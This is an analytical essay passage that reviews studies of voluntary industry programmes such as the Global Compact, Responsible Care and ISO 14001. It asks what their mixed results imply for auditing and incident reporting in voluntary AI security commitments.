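*“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) tested whether joining a voluntary programme predicted better conduct among 2,950 US companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which were members. It used analysts' ratings that list each company's "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths include a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, which a company can get cheaply. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour abuses in the supply chain, which are expensive to fix. Earlier research had found that environmental concerns in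 these ratings tracked actual pollution, but strengths did not.

After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than other companies did over the same years. Berliner and Prakash describe this as "more of the good along with more of the bad".

They guarded against selection mainly by comparing changes, so a company that had always been worse than others could not distort the result. They also ran two checks. In one, they used the number of companies in the same industry that had joined the year before, assuming that a company copies its peers when deciding whether to join but that the peers' membership does not otherwise affect its conduct. In the other, they matched members with non-members of similar size and profits. Concerns rose in both checks.

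The increase has other possible explanations. If a scandal hits a whole industry, many of its companies may join the Compact just as their concerns are multiplying. Membership might also attract more scrutiny from analysts. Berliner and Prakash found no sign of this for concerns, but their test could not compare each company with itself. With only 42 members, a few troubled companies could shift the average. The study is good evidence that joining did not predict improvement on costly problems, and weaker evidence that it made companies behave worse.

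### What happened when Responsible Care brought in auditors

By 2002 the chemical industry was telling critics that it had replaced its programme's old codes with a modern management system, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required every member to have outside auditors certify that system.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. A preliminary conference draft of the paper, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), had reported that members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants after certification began, and Berliner and Prakash cited that draft as evidence that monitoring changes behaviour. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation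 of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents.

The scope of the audits may explain this. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the programme still set no emissions limit for plants. A voluntary code also had less to add as regulation expanded. According to the 2013 draft, government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

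The American Chemistry Council now publishes figures on its members' progress, but they leave out non-members, so they can't show whether the programme works. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017. It also discloses a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants. The number of facilities reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, so average emissions per facility fell by about 10%.

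### Better results under ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and the model for Responsible Care's certification. Outside auditors certify facilities that meet the standard, which likewise sets no emission limits. Yet Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied over 3,000 large US sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they found that joining also improved facilities' compliance with government regulations.

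Several other studies found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, according to *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, a draft by Nemati, Zheng and Hu. The three researchers suspect that facilities differ in ways an average doesn't show, since a heavy polluter might seek a certificate mainly to reduce public pressure and inspections. In their published study of transport equipment makers, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (2019), they conclude that encouraging certification might be an effective way to reduce toxic releases at large firms. An outside audit can therefore accompany better conduct, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that it will.

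### Which design features went with better results

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators set up to police their own safety. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

| Programme | Who checked members | What a failing member risked | What researchers found |
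|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the members themselves | Expulsion, which the association had not used | No faster cuts in emissions, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors, who examined management systems | Expulsion | No discernible effect of the audits |
| Climate Challenge | The Department of Energy, using members' own reports | Nothing | No difference overall; early joiners did better |
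| Global Compact | Nobody | Removal after years without a report | More policies, but also more serious problems |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate | Mixed, with lower emissions in some large studies |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute, with a regulator behind it | Inspection or a shutdown | Lower accident risk, according to one case history |

The evidence most consistently links better conduct to pressure from someone with power over members. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they also need clear, impartial evaluation, often by third parties. In *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak (2002) examined cases in four countries and concluded that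 companies and regulators carried out their agreements when the regulators could credibly commit to the agreements' aims.

However, selection also affects comparisons between programmes. The nuclear industry had few companies and little competition, which may have made cooperation easier regardless of the rules. According to Jennifer Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations, such codes emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted. Outside pressure might have improved those industries even without a code.

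The chemical industry's experience suggests asking whether the auditors that some AI companies have agreed to hire will test how well a safeguard works or only confirm that a procedure exists.

### What AI security doesn't have

These studies depended on common units. Chemical plants reported the same substances in pounds, and researchers could divide a utility's tons of carbon dioxide by the electricity it generated. The law also required non-members to report, so researchers had a comparison group. Even so, the researchers disagreed about what the programmes achieved.

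AI security has few agreed measures of outcomes. Vulnerability counts depend on what a company includes, as Project Glasswing's figures showed. The number of successful attacks would be a better measure, but victims may not notice attacks or may keep them secret. The most serious incidents are rare, so a company with none may be careful or lucky.

Better reporting could make members look worse. If the companies in NVIDIA's alliance started disclosing their agents' incidents and other companies didn't, the public record would show more incidents among members, much as careful reporting may have made Responsible Care's members appear to pollute more.

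The small number of AI companies is another limit. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, while the White House commitments had 16 signatories, and very few other companies build comparable models. AI products also change so quickly that a company's record from 2023 may cover models it no longer sells.

King and Lenox warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". Governments could make such a study more feasible for AI by requiring all large developers to report the same kinds of incidents, whether or not they had joined a voluntary programme. Reporting would have to start before the next programme does, because researchers also need to know how its future members behaved before they joined.
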